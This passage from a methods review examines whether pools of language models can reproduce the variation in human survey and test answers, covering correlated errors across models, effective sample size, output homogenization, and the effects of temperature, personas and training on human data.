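Combining models helped about as little as these figures imply. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6 per cent lower than teams of copies of one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. That tendency explains only about 17 per cent of the error shared across a model's runs. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the tendency, two models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

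The study's main limitation for this report is that it compared models with the true answers, not with people's guesses. People also misjudge quantities, and they may make some of the same errors that the models share. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use a reasoning mode, so the figures may differ for today's leading models.

### What 150 runs are worth

The last calculation concerns repeated runs. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Leslie Kish's formula from the 1960s converts such a sample into an equivalent number of independent respondents:

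$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size of a model pool is *N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the total number of runs, *n* is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the intra-model correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between models. With ten models, 15 runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 150/9.4, or about 16. A researcher who treated the 150 runs as independent people would report a standard error about three times too small.

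More runs per model would hardly help. Even with unlimited runs, the ten models would be equivalent to only 10/0.6, or about 17, respondents. With 15 runs per model, it would take 94 models to match 150 people.

The value of 0.6 is an illustration, and real pools can be worse. In the six-model algebra pool, about three quarters of the variance in ability was between models, so its 900 runs gave about as much information as eight independent respondents.

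The width of a pool is just as uncertain. Suppose ten models are a random sample from a large population of models whose average scores follow a bell curve. The 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between models runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, so a different ten models could easily give a much narrower or wider pool.

Kish's formula also treats the models as unrelated. If they share errors, pooling them reduces the error even less than the formula predicts. With Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations, 30 answers from one model reduce the squared error as much as 1.10 independent answers would, and 30 answers from 30 different models reduce it as much as 1.65 would. An unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1.69 independent answers.

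### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran the largest study of shared mistakes. They used published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two leaderboards, websites that rank models by test results. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

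| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because good distractors attract people too. If the people who miss a question split 60, 25 and 15 per cent among its three wrong options, two of them would agree about 45 per cent of the time without having anything special in common, compared with 33 per cent under random choice. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so their figures show that models share mistakes but not whether people make the same ones. Mistakes that people also make would help a pool meant to imitate people.

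Two models agreed more often when they shared a company or a basic design, or when both were highly accurate. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 6.6 points for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared basic design and 5.0 for high accuracy.

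A pool of strong models from many companies may therefore be less varied than it looks. Part of the effect of accuracy could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, the good models will all give the right answer and be counted as making the same error.

Later studies found similar patterns on other tests:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same distractor 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent.
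- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. Their right and wrong marks correlated at 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them, which made the 17 models worth fewer than three independent voters. Marks also correlate because some questions are hard for everyone, people included.

Some of the highest correlations in this literature partly result from how the researchers calculated them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events and subtracted the outcome, 1 if the event had happened and 0 if not. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts is enough to make their errors correlate. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random would have an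 error correlation of 0.75. The human range is also not a fair comparison, because it comes from an older paper that used different questions.

Kim and colleagues' third test has the same problem. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The differences correlated at about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. They would have correlated at 0.5 even if all the human and model ratings had been unrelated and equally varied, because the same human rating was subtracted from both models' ratings.

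#### Open-ended answers

In open-ended writing, *Artificial Hivemind* found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

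Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among answers with different ideas, so the excess is real, but an average similarity of 0.71 between two models may mean only that both answered the same question.

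*Artificial Hivemind* also took the 50 most similar answers to each question, out of 1,250 from 25 models, and found that they came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models are therefore still partly distinguishable, so mixing them adds some variety.

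Neither paper compares models with humans, but *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics exercises and essay feedback written by models with those written by humans. The models' texts were 78 per cent more alike in wording and 51 per cent more alike in meaning. The models' texts also included fewer kinds of work for pupils and relied on the most conventional teaching routines. If all models favour what is already most common among people, pooling them would preserve this shared deviation.

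### Three different models in one discussion

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether mixing models makes a group's ideas more varied. Three agents, each a language model with an assigned role, discussed a topic in AI research and wrote a joint proposal. In the main experiments, all three ran on DeepSeek-V3. In an additional test, one ran on DeepSeek-V3, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct proposals from the similarity of their embeddings.

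| Agents' roles | One model | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| First-year doctoral students | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |
| First-year doctoral students, larger test | 2.76 | 3.40 | +23% |

Of the first three changes, only the 34 per cent increase is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude from all three that mixing models helps when the roles carry authority but not when the agents are equals. Their larger test contradicts this, because the doctoral students' proposals became more varied on 19 of 20 topics when the models differed.

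The smaller test covered five topics with 25 discussions each, while the single-model figures come from 20 topics with 50 discussions each. Fewer proposals leave less room for distinct ideas, which may have hidden a gain. The larger test used the same number of topics and discussions as the single-model experiment, so it deserves more weight.

Using different models therefore probably made the proposals more varied. It is less clear that the mixture was better than its best member, because this comparison has no results for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. The study also has no human proposals to compare against.

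A discussion also differs from a model pool because all three models shaped each proposal, whereas the runs in a pool answer separately. Contact between agents can itself remove variety. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see each other's estimates and revise their own, the typical spread within a team fell by 93 per cent, while the error the copies shared hardly changed.

### Where the shared answers come from

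Most studies that measure similarity between models only suggest reasons for it. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data and contamination with text written by other models, and leaves the causes to later work. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback and similar design, but does not try to separate them. Kim and colleagues measured how similarity is associated with a shared company and design, but these associations do not isolate a cause, because two models from one company may also share data, staff and training methods.

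Part of the similarity between models may come from the test itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended almost entirely on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Repeated answers from a single model showed a pattern only when the questions shared a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) or worked examples in the prompt. Anyone building a pool should therefore vary the order of the options before concluding that two models share a misunderstanding.

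#### Text from the first stage of training

In pretraining, models learn to continue a huge amount of text. They later learn to behave as assistants. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models' most common answers come mainly from pretraining.

To test this directly, they had three base models, which have had little or no training as assistants, complete a reply that began "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while OLMo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85 per cent and Qwen3 8B did so in 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. A pool of these models would therefore have two popular metaphors for time but only one each for doubt and language. With a plainer opening, the answers were more varied.

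In an earlier experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples and added a single metaphor for each topic. The added metaphor appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of later answers if it used the model's most common comparison, but in 1 to 12 per cent if it used the sixth most common. The model did not start using metaphors it would not normally produce, such as time as a sandwich.

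Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results don't quite support this, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven copies of it, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more examples. The experiments do show that the preferences exist before fine-tuning, at least in these models. The preferences may come from particular patterns in the pretraining text, but this is an inference, since the researchers did not analyse that text in detail. A preliminary check found that word frequency alone did not predict the favourites.

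#### Teachers and preference tuning

Later training can still greatly reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied versions of Olmo 3 7B that start from the same base model. They gave each version 15 kinds of task, took 16 answers to every prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version | After fine-tuning on examples | Change from preference tuning | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
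|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7% | 93% |

Each change is given as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version was trained on answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers marked as better and worse, then removed most of that regained variety.

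These measurements are good evidence that fine-tuning and preference tuning narrow a model's answers. They are weaker evidence about the two teachers, because the two versions' examples also differed in content and format. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one programming test, 38 per cent of the loss remained.

The study also covers only one family of models. Two models that each give a narrow range of answers could still make a varied pool if their most common answers differ. Distillation would plausibly make models more alike if many of them learned from the same few teachers, but Karouzos and colleagues did not test whether models with a common teacher give more similar answers.

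The amount of narrowing also differs between models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 3.6 for the version trained as an assistant. The assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B averaged 7.3 and 7.9. The paper treats this as confirmation that assistant training causes the narrowing. The comparison is reasonable for Qwen, but the paper doesn't compare the other two models with their own base versions, so part of their difference from the Qwen base model may have other causes.

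Evidence that companies' models have learned from one another is mostly indirect. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested whether models gave inconsistent accounts of their identity when given manipulative prompts, and whether their answers resembled other models'. It found strong signs of distillation in most models tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. But a model can also pick up another chatbot's name from conversations posted online, and some of the prompts invited role-play. Similar answers don't settle the matter either, because distillation is only a proposed explanation for them.

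The training experiments described here all measured how varied a model's written answers are. None examined why different models find the same school questions hard, so any explanation for the shared deviation in difficulty is still a guess.

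## Temperature, prompts and training on human answers as sources of variation

Researchers can also get more varied answers from a single model by raising its sampling temperature, changing its prompt, showing it real people's answers, or training it on them. Choosing answers at random would also widen the distribution, so a test of these methods has to measure more than variation. Suchecki and Florès propose testing whether a simulated respondent is about as predictable from its persona as a real person with the same profile is.

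### Where a higher temperature helped

The best results for temperature come from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order or what to bid. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used 11 models in place of the participants in nine published laboratory experiments. The models often reproduced the published effects, but their answers were bunched together. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread made up more than 70 per cent of the total mismatch in four of the nine experiments.

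They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of people and of model runs that answer *x* or less, it is

$$W = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx$$

Zhang and colleagues then tried nine temperatures between 0.5 and 4, combined with rules that stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens. The best settings cut the distance by 12 to 76 per cent for Qwen 2.5 32B, depending on the experiment, and by 4 to 51 per cent for the 7B version. In most of the experiments, the tuned 32B model came as close to the human answers as GPT-4 or the larger Qwen 72B did with default settings.

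These gains are large, but the researchers chose the best setting for each experiment using the same human answers that they used to judge it. The best setting also differed between experiments, so somebody simulating a new one would not know which to use. Qwen 32B caught up with the 72B model at a temperature of 3 in a study of pricing contracts, but needed 3.5 or 4 in an auction study. High temperatures also produced many unusable answers. The models had three attempts at each answer, and the researchers left out runs that still failed. These failed runs often became much more common above a temperature of 1.5.

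Adding random noise to a model's answers can also lower the Wasserstein distance without making the model decide more like people do. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 has a distance of 1.2, while a five-sided die has a distance of 0, even though rolling a die is nothing like how people decide. Real decisions in these experiments are not uniformly random, so this example is extreme, but a smaller distance after adding noise is weak evidence of human-like variation.

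### Where it changed almost nothing

Several studies from 2026 found that temperature had little effect. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate somebody's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". For the sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31 out of 5, while Llama gave a 5 every time at a temperature of 1. On a subset of the sentences, Llama's ratings remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

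The softmax formula explains how this can happen. The table assumes a question with five options, where the four less popular ones are equally likely.

| Favourite's probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

Doubling the temperature changes a moderately confident model's answers a great deal but barely affects those of a very confident model. Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated runs of one model add noise around a single judgement, whereas people's judgements themselves differ.

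Models differ widely in how much their answers vary between runs. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 1 produced 72 per cent of human variability, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 per cent for Gemma 4 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the words that people and three models associate with a given word. At every temperature, the models' answers were less varied than those of 100 people, and the answers of the largest model, a Qwen, hardly varied even at a temperature of 2. The few associations it gave were typical of people, while the models with more varied answers generally gave less typical ones.

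*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tested base and assistant models on survey experiments with descriptions of imaginary people. The assistant models' answers varied less than people's. The base models, which lack the assistant training that narrows a model's answers, varied more than the assistants but gave many more invalid answers.

### More spread without better respondents

A higher temperature may not make the simulated people more realistic, even when it makes their answers more varied. Kumagae and Kaneko tested this on six models with the World Values Survey. On their measure of overall spread, where human answers score 1, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.81 at a temperature of 0.1 to 1.09 at 1.5. Two other models passed 1, and the other three barely changed.

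But changing the temperature altered the distance from the hardest-to-match people to their nearest simulated neighbours by at most 0.033 for any model. At every temperature, that distance was still larger than in a sample with each answer drawn independently from the human frequencies. A researcher could therefore tune Qwen's temperature until its overall spread exactly matched the human spread, and the simulated sample would still lack some kinds of people.

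Longer reasoning had nearly the opposite effect in the two models tested. It narrowed the overall spread, but turning reasoning on brought GPT-5.4-nano's respondents closer to the hard-to-match people.

A change in temperature can also change individual answers while leaving their distribution nearly the same. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the means and standard deviations of simulated survey scores were nearly the same at three temperatures. Individual respondents' scores changed considerably more, although they remained strongly correlated across temperatures.

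Temperature also affects the average answer on an ordered scale. If the options in the first section's three-option example are answers of 3, 2 and 1, the average falls from 2.85 at a temperature of 0.5 to 2.32 at a temperature of 2, closer to the middle of the scale. If a model had the right average but too little spread, raising its temperature would widen the spread but make the average wrong. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature also made predictions of national survey averages worse, with every prompt tested.

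Raising the temperature can also make answers incoherent or invalid. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that variance and invalid answers rose together, and used a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models were incoherent at a temperature of 2. Mistral was still usable at that setting, but its ratings were hardly different from those at 0.2.

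Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, compared temperature, personas and a mixture of models on the same task. They asked people and eight reasoning models how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops dying after a drought. Each of the 210 items had ratings from 25 to 30 people, and each model rated every item 30 times. When they raised the temperature on a sample of the items, models often produced endless random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's. Personas had a limited effect. Combining all the models' answers brought the distribution closer to people's, but the match was still much weaker than that between two human samples.

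### Fitting the temperature to real pupils

A fairer test of temperature might give each model the setting that suits it best. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* for 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 549 NAEP questions on reading, history and economics and 504 Cambridge reading questions. For each question, they took the probability that a model assigned to each option, averaged over four orderings of the options, instead of sampling answers. They then found the temperature for each model that brought these probabilities closest to the shares of pupils choosing each option.

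Säuberli and colleagues fitted and tested the temperature on the same questions, separately for each model and each group of pupils. As they note, the results therefore show the best that temperature can do.

The baseline for comparison ignored the content of the questions. It gave the right answer the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest of the four levels of Cambridge questions. On all the other questions, a model at its ideal temperature was no better a guide to pupils' choices than knowing which answer was correct and roughly how often pupils got questions right.

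Adjusting the temperature corrected large models' confidence, which had been far too high, but it did not correct which distractors they rated most likely or which questions they were least likely to get right. The probability they gave the right answer correlated with the pupils' pass rates at 0.32 to 0.56 on the easiest Cambridge questions, but much less on most of the others. Among some history questions for fourth-graders, models were significantly more confident on those that more pupils missed.

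### Random text and one-line personas

Changing the prompt can add more variation than changing the temperature, because it gives each simulated respondent a different starting point. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) made an early comparison using ten models, all now old, with 7 billion parameters each. One task was to name the colour that goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Every simulated respondent answered twice, as real people had in an earlier experiment, so the researchers could compare variation within and between respondents.

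One study tested higher temperatures and four kinds of prompt. One had no introduction, one described a person, one began with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and one began with a scrambled Wikipedia sentence. No model reached the human score for differences between individuals. Prompts raised the score more than temperature did, and the unrelated and scrambled sentences raised it more than the descriptions of a person.

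It would be odd if nonsense made a model more like a population of people. Part of the effect may come from the score, which averages the absolute difference between the two kinds of variation. If everyone drew colours at random from one shared list, some people's two choices would happen to be close and others' far apart, so the score would be above zero even though all the respondents were alike.

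Murthy and colleagues' second task distinguishes noise from structure more clearly. They asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about American politicians. People are more likely to hold several distinct concepts of a politician than of an animal, with estimated probabilities of 0.69 and 0.43. The models showed no such difference. Two simulated respondents agreed no more often than two people do, but the analysis rarely found distinct groups among them, so their disagreement was mostly unstructured.

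In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) measured how much detail a persona needs. Seven models from different companies answered 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, all on topics where people hold different views. Yao gave the models 20 personas at four levels of detail, from a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" to a life story of about 150 words. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured the average distance between their embeddings.

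Giving the model an occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in diversity. It raised the diversity measure about 2.5 times as much as the best simple alternative, which was to assign the model one of five personality descriptions. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. Raising the temperature also had a negligible effect, but the increase was only from 0.7 to 1. Adding age, race, gender and location to the occupation made the answers less varied in three of the seven models. About 60 more words on education, income and politics added almost no diversity.

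Using more personas covered a wider range of opinions than using longer ones. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59 to 82 per cent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is due to chance, since two random halves of the answers without personas also differed by about 30 per cent on this measure.

The method needs no data from people, so there is little reason to expect its results to match human answers. Yao measured how widely the opinions ranged but did not compare them with human answers, and acknowledges that even irrelevant opinions could raise the score. Part of the gain from adding a one-line occupation may arise because different prompts produce different text, an effect Murthy and colleagues got from random sentences. A persona can also determine too much of the answer, as in Suchecki and Florès's simulations.

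Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning before each decision. In many of the experiments, this brought the average of its decisions closer to the human average, but it seldom made their spread closer to the human spread. In repeated decisions, the model often reasoned that an uncertain situation called for caution and then made the same choice every round, while people kept changing their choices, frequently for no good reason. A pool of models that each settle on a fixed choice also lacks this variation within one person over time.

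### Starting from a real person's answers

Basing each simulated respondent on a different person's answers is a more direct way to reproduce the variation among people. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, used a panel of 2,058 people who had completed 15 psychological questionnaires. They gave a model one person's exact answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in another as that person.

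For one questionnaire, about whether people always look for the best option, the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's answers measured how fully it used the five-point scale. Entropy is 0 bits if all answers are the same and 2.32 bits if all five options are equally common.

| Respondents | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Llama without a person's answers | 1.24 bits |
| Llama with a person's answers to a personality test | 2.01 bits |
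| People | 2.20 bits |

Without a person's answers, the model put 60 per cent of its responses on the midpoint and never used 2 or 4. Its responses still varied about as much as people's, as measured by variance, because the rest were at the two ends of the scale. A researcher who checked only the variance would have missed the problem. Raising the temperature never produced a comparable improvement.

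Lee and Wang also tested whether the simulated answers reproduced the correlations between questionnaires. For example, if anxious people tend to be less sociable, the simulated anxious people should be too. A higher temperature made the simulated correlations less accurate in all three models they tested. The table shows the average error in these correlations across six pairs of questionnaires.

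| Model | Default temperature | 0.2 higher | 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Over a larger set of 139 pairs at the default temperatures, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73, and 83 to 87 per cent had the same sign as the human ones. This is much better than a higher temperature or a short persona has achieved, because it concerns how one respondent's answers relate to each other.

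The sizes of the correlations were less accurate, with an average error of 0.19 to 0.32. Each simulated correlation came from only 40 respondents, so chance alone would produce an error of about 0.13. A real correlation is the same in both directions, but Qwen's correlation between empathy and conscientiousness was 0.63 when it started from the empathy answers and −0.41 when it started from the conscientiousness answers.

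The simulated people also resembled the real people they were based on only loosely. Simulated and real scores on the new questionnaire correlated at 0.15 to 0.21 on average. With answers to 14 questionnaires instead of one, the correlation for Llama rose to 0.42.

The method needs a real person's answers for every person it simulates. It can extend an existing panel to a new questionnaire, but it does not supply new people. It may also stop working after a model update. Lee and Wang compared three Llama releases, and the newest was the worst on two of their three main measures.

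### A few agents to stand for many people

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, need answers from a population too, but try to represent it with only a handful of simulated respondents. Each one, which they call an agent, is a model whose prompt contains a few questions with real people's answers, usually three. The problem is to choose a set of agents *L* so that every person has a similar agent. They define the gap between the agents and a population of *N* people as

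$$g(L) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h} \min_{l \in L} \mathrm{dist}(h, l)$$

which is the average distance from each person *h* to the nearest agent *l*.

Checking every possible set of agents would take far too long, but a greedy procedure can find a good one. It picks the agent that reduces the gap most, then the one that reduces it most given the first, and so on. Because each extra agent helps less than the one before, this procedure would achieve at least 63 per cent of the largest possible reduction if it could consider all possible agents. Even one pass over all the agents is too slow, so Nguyen and colleagues tried shortcuts. In one, they added the example answers to each prompt greedily, one at a time. In another, they first built one agent per person, with examples chosen to imitate that person, and then selected among those agents.

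The evaluation used 50 pupils and 40 mathematics questions from Eedi, half for building the agents and half for testing them. The distance between a pupil and an agent is the share of questions that one answers correctly and the other incorrectly. The table shows the results for ten agents, averaged over six models from Phi-4-mini to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Ten simulated respondents | Average gap on new questions |
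|---|---|
| Ten runs of one random agent | 0.40 |
| Ten random agents | 0.38 |
| Greedy choice from a random selection | 0.36 |
| One agent per pupil, then greedy choice | 0.34 |
| Examples added greedily | 0.33 |
| Ten coin-tossers (calculated) | 0.33 |

Choosing the agents carefully helped, but the last row, which follows from the binomial distribution, shows that even random answers can score well on this measure. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each of 20 questions will differ from a given pupil on ten of them on average. The nearest of ten coin-tossers will differ on only about 6.6, or 33 per cent, if the nearest is chosen on the test questions themselves, as the formula implies. The best agents did about as well as that.

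An agent representing pupils who were good at mental multiplication but weak on fractions showed a similar pattern on the new questions, which is better evidence that the agents picked up real patterns in pupils' abilities. The researchers also report smaller gaps than the baselines on American opinion questions, with 500 people, and on descriptions of paintings. For the paintings, though, the 100 "humans" were language models with different personalities.

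The experiment used new questions but the same people whose answers had built the agents, so it does not test a new population. The gap also does not measure how many people each agent represents. One agent might be nearest to 30 pupils and another to one, and counting the ten agents equally would then give the wrong proportions. A researcher could weight the agents by how many people each represents, but that again uses the real answers.

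### Models trained on human behaviour

Models can also be trained on human answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks, including economic games and a personality questionnaire. One was Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. The table lists the models that were among the five best at either predicting individuals or matching the human distribution. The first two columns of figures are averages over nine tasks. The other two come from one task, in which a model predicts a person's answer to a personality question from demographic facts.

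| Model | Standard deviation relative to people | Error in the mean (human standard deviations) | Individual answers right | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 24.7% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 30.5% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 32.4% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 29.2% | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 27.0% | 0.77 |
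| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 29.7% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 30.7% | 0.73 |

Centaur's answers had nearly the full human spread, while those of the general models had between 0.53 and 0.70 of it. But Centaur ranked 18th out of 20 at predicting individuals. On the personality questions it was right 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choice among five answers.

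A model that reproduces the spread of human answers must lose some accuracy. If 60 per cent of people answer yes to a question and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a model that always answers yes is right 60 per cent of the time, but its answers have no variance. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time has the correct variance but is right only 52 per cent of the time. A low score for individuals therefore does not prove that Centaur's variation is noise, but it does mean that much of the variation is unrelated to who the person is.

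The first two columns also allow a rough estimate of how much pooling could help. Models whose means are all close to the human one cannot differ much from each other. For the six general models in the table, the average within-model variance is about 0.37 of the human variance. The between-model variance can be no larger than the average squared error of the means, which is about 0.14. A pool with equal numbers of answers from each would then have a standard deviation of at most

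$$\sqrt{0.37 + 0.14} \approx 0.71$$

of the human one, barely more than Gemini 3.1 Pro has alone. The published figures are averages over tasks, so the limit is approximate and could be wrong for any single task. Still, it suggests that a pool of accurate models has no easy way to reach Centaur's 0.93.

Huang, Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B on 649,394 examples of human behaviour. This improved the match with human distributions by 46 to 63 per cent and the prediction of individuals by 4 to 12 per cent, so training does not have to sacrifice one for the other.

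The test contained none of the training examples, but it drew on the same kinds of source, including the same collection of games and the same personality questionnaire. The gains are therefore weak evidence that training would help on a new survey. Centaur provides somewhat better evidence, because it was trained on experiments and its answers to a personality questionnaire still varied widely. However, training does not always carry over, as He-Yueya and colleagues found with new mathematics questions.

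### Competition from last year's survey

A researcher with enough human data to tune, prompt or train a model can also use that data to estimate the spread of answers without a model. In Bafna and colleagues' Baltimore survey, a baseline built from the real answers from 2025 had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the variances of answers to the new questions in 2026, compared with 0.31 for the simulation.

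Even the 0.31 correlation depended on the mixture of question formats. Among the 12 questions with the same five-point scale, it was 0.03. The correlation rose to 0.66 once the researchers allowed for the average answer, which limits how large the variance can be, so the simulated answers did partly reflect which questions divide people.

But the model missed a simple source of variation, which is that some people have not heard of what they are asked about. One new question asked respondents which of 11 neighbourhoods they did not know. The model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about one called Homeland, but 56 per cent of the real respondents said they did not know it.
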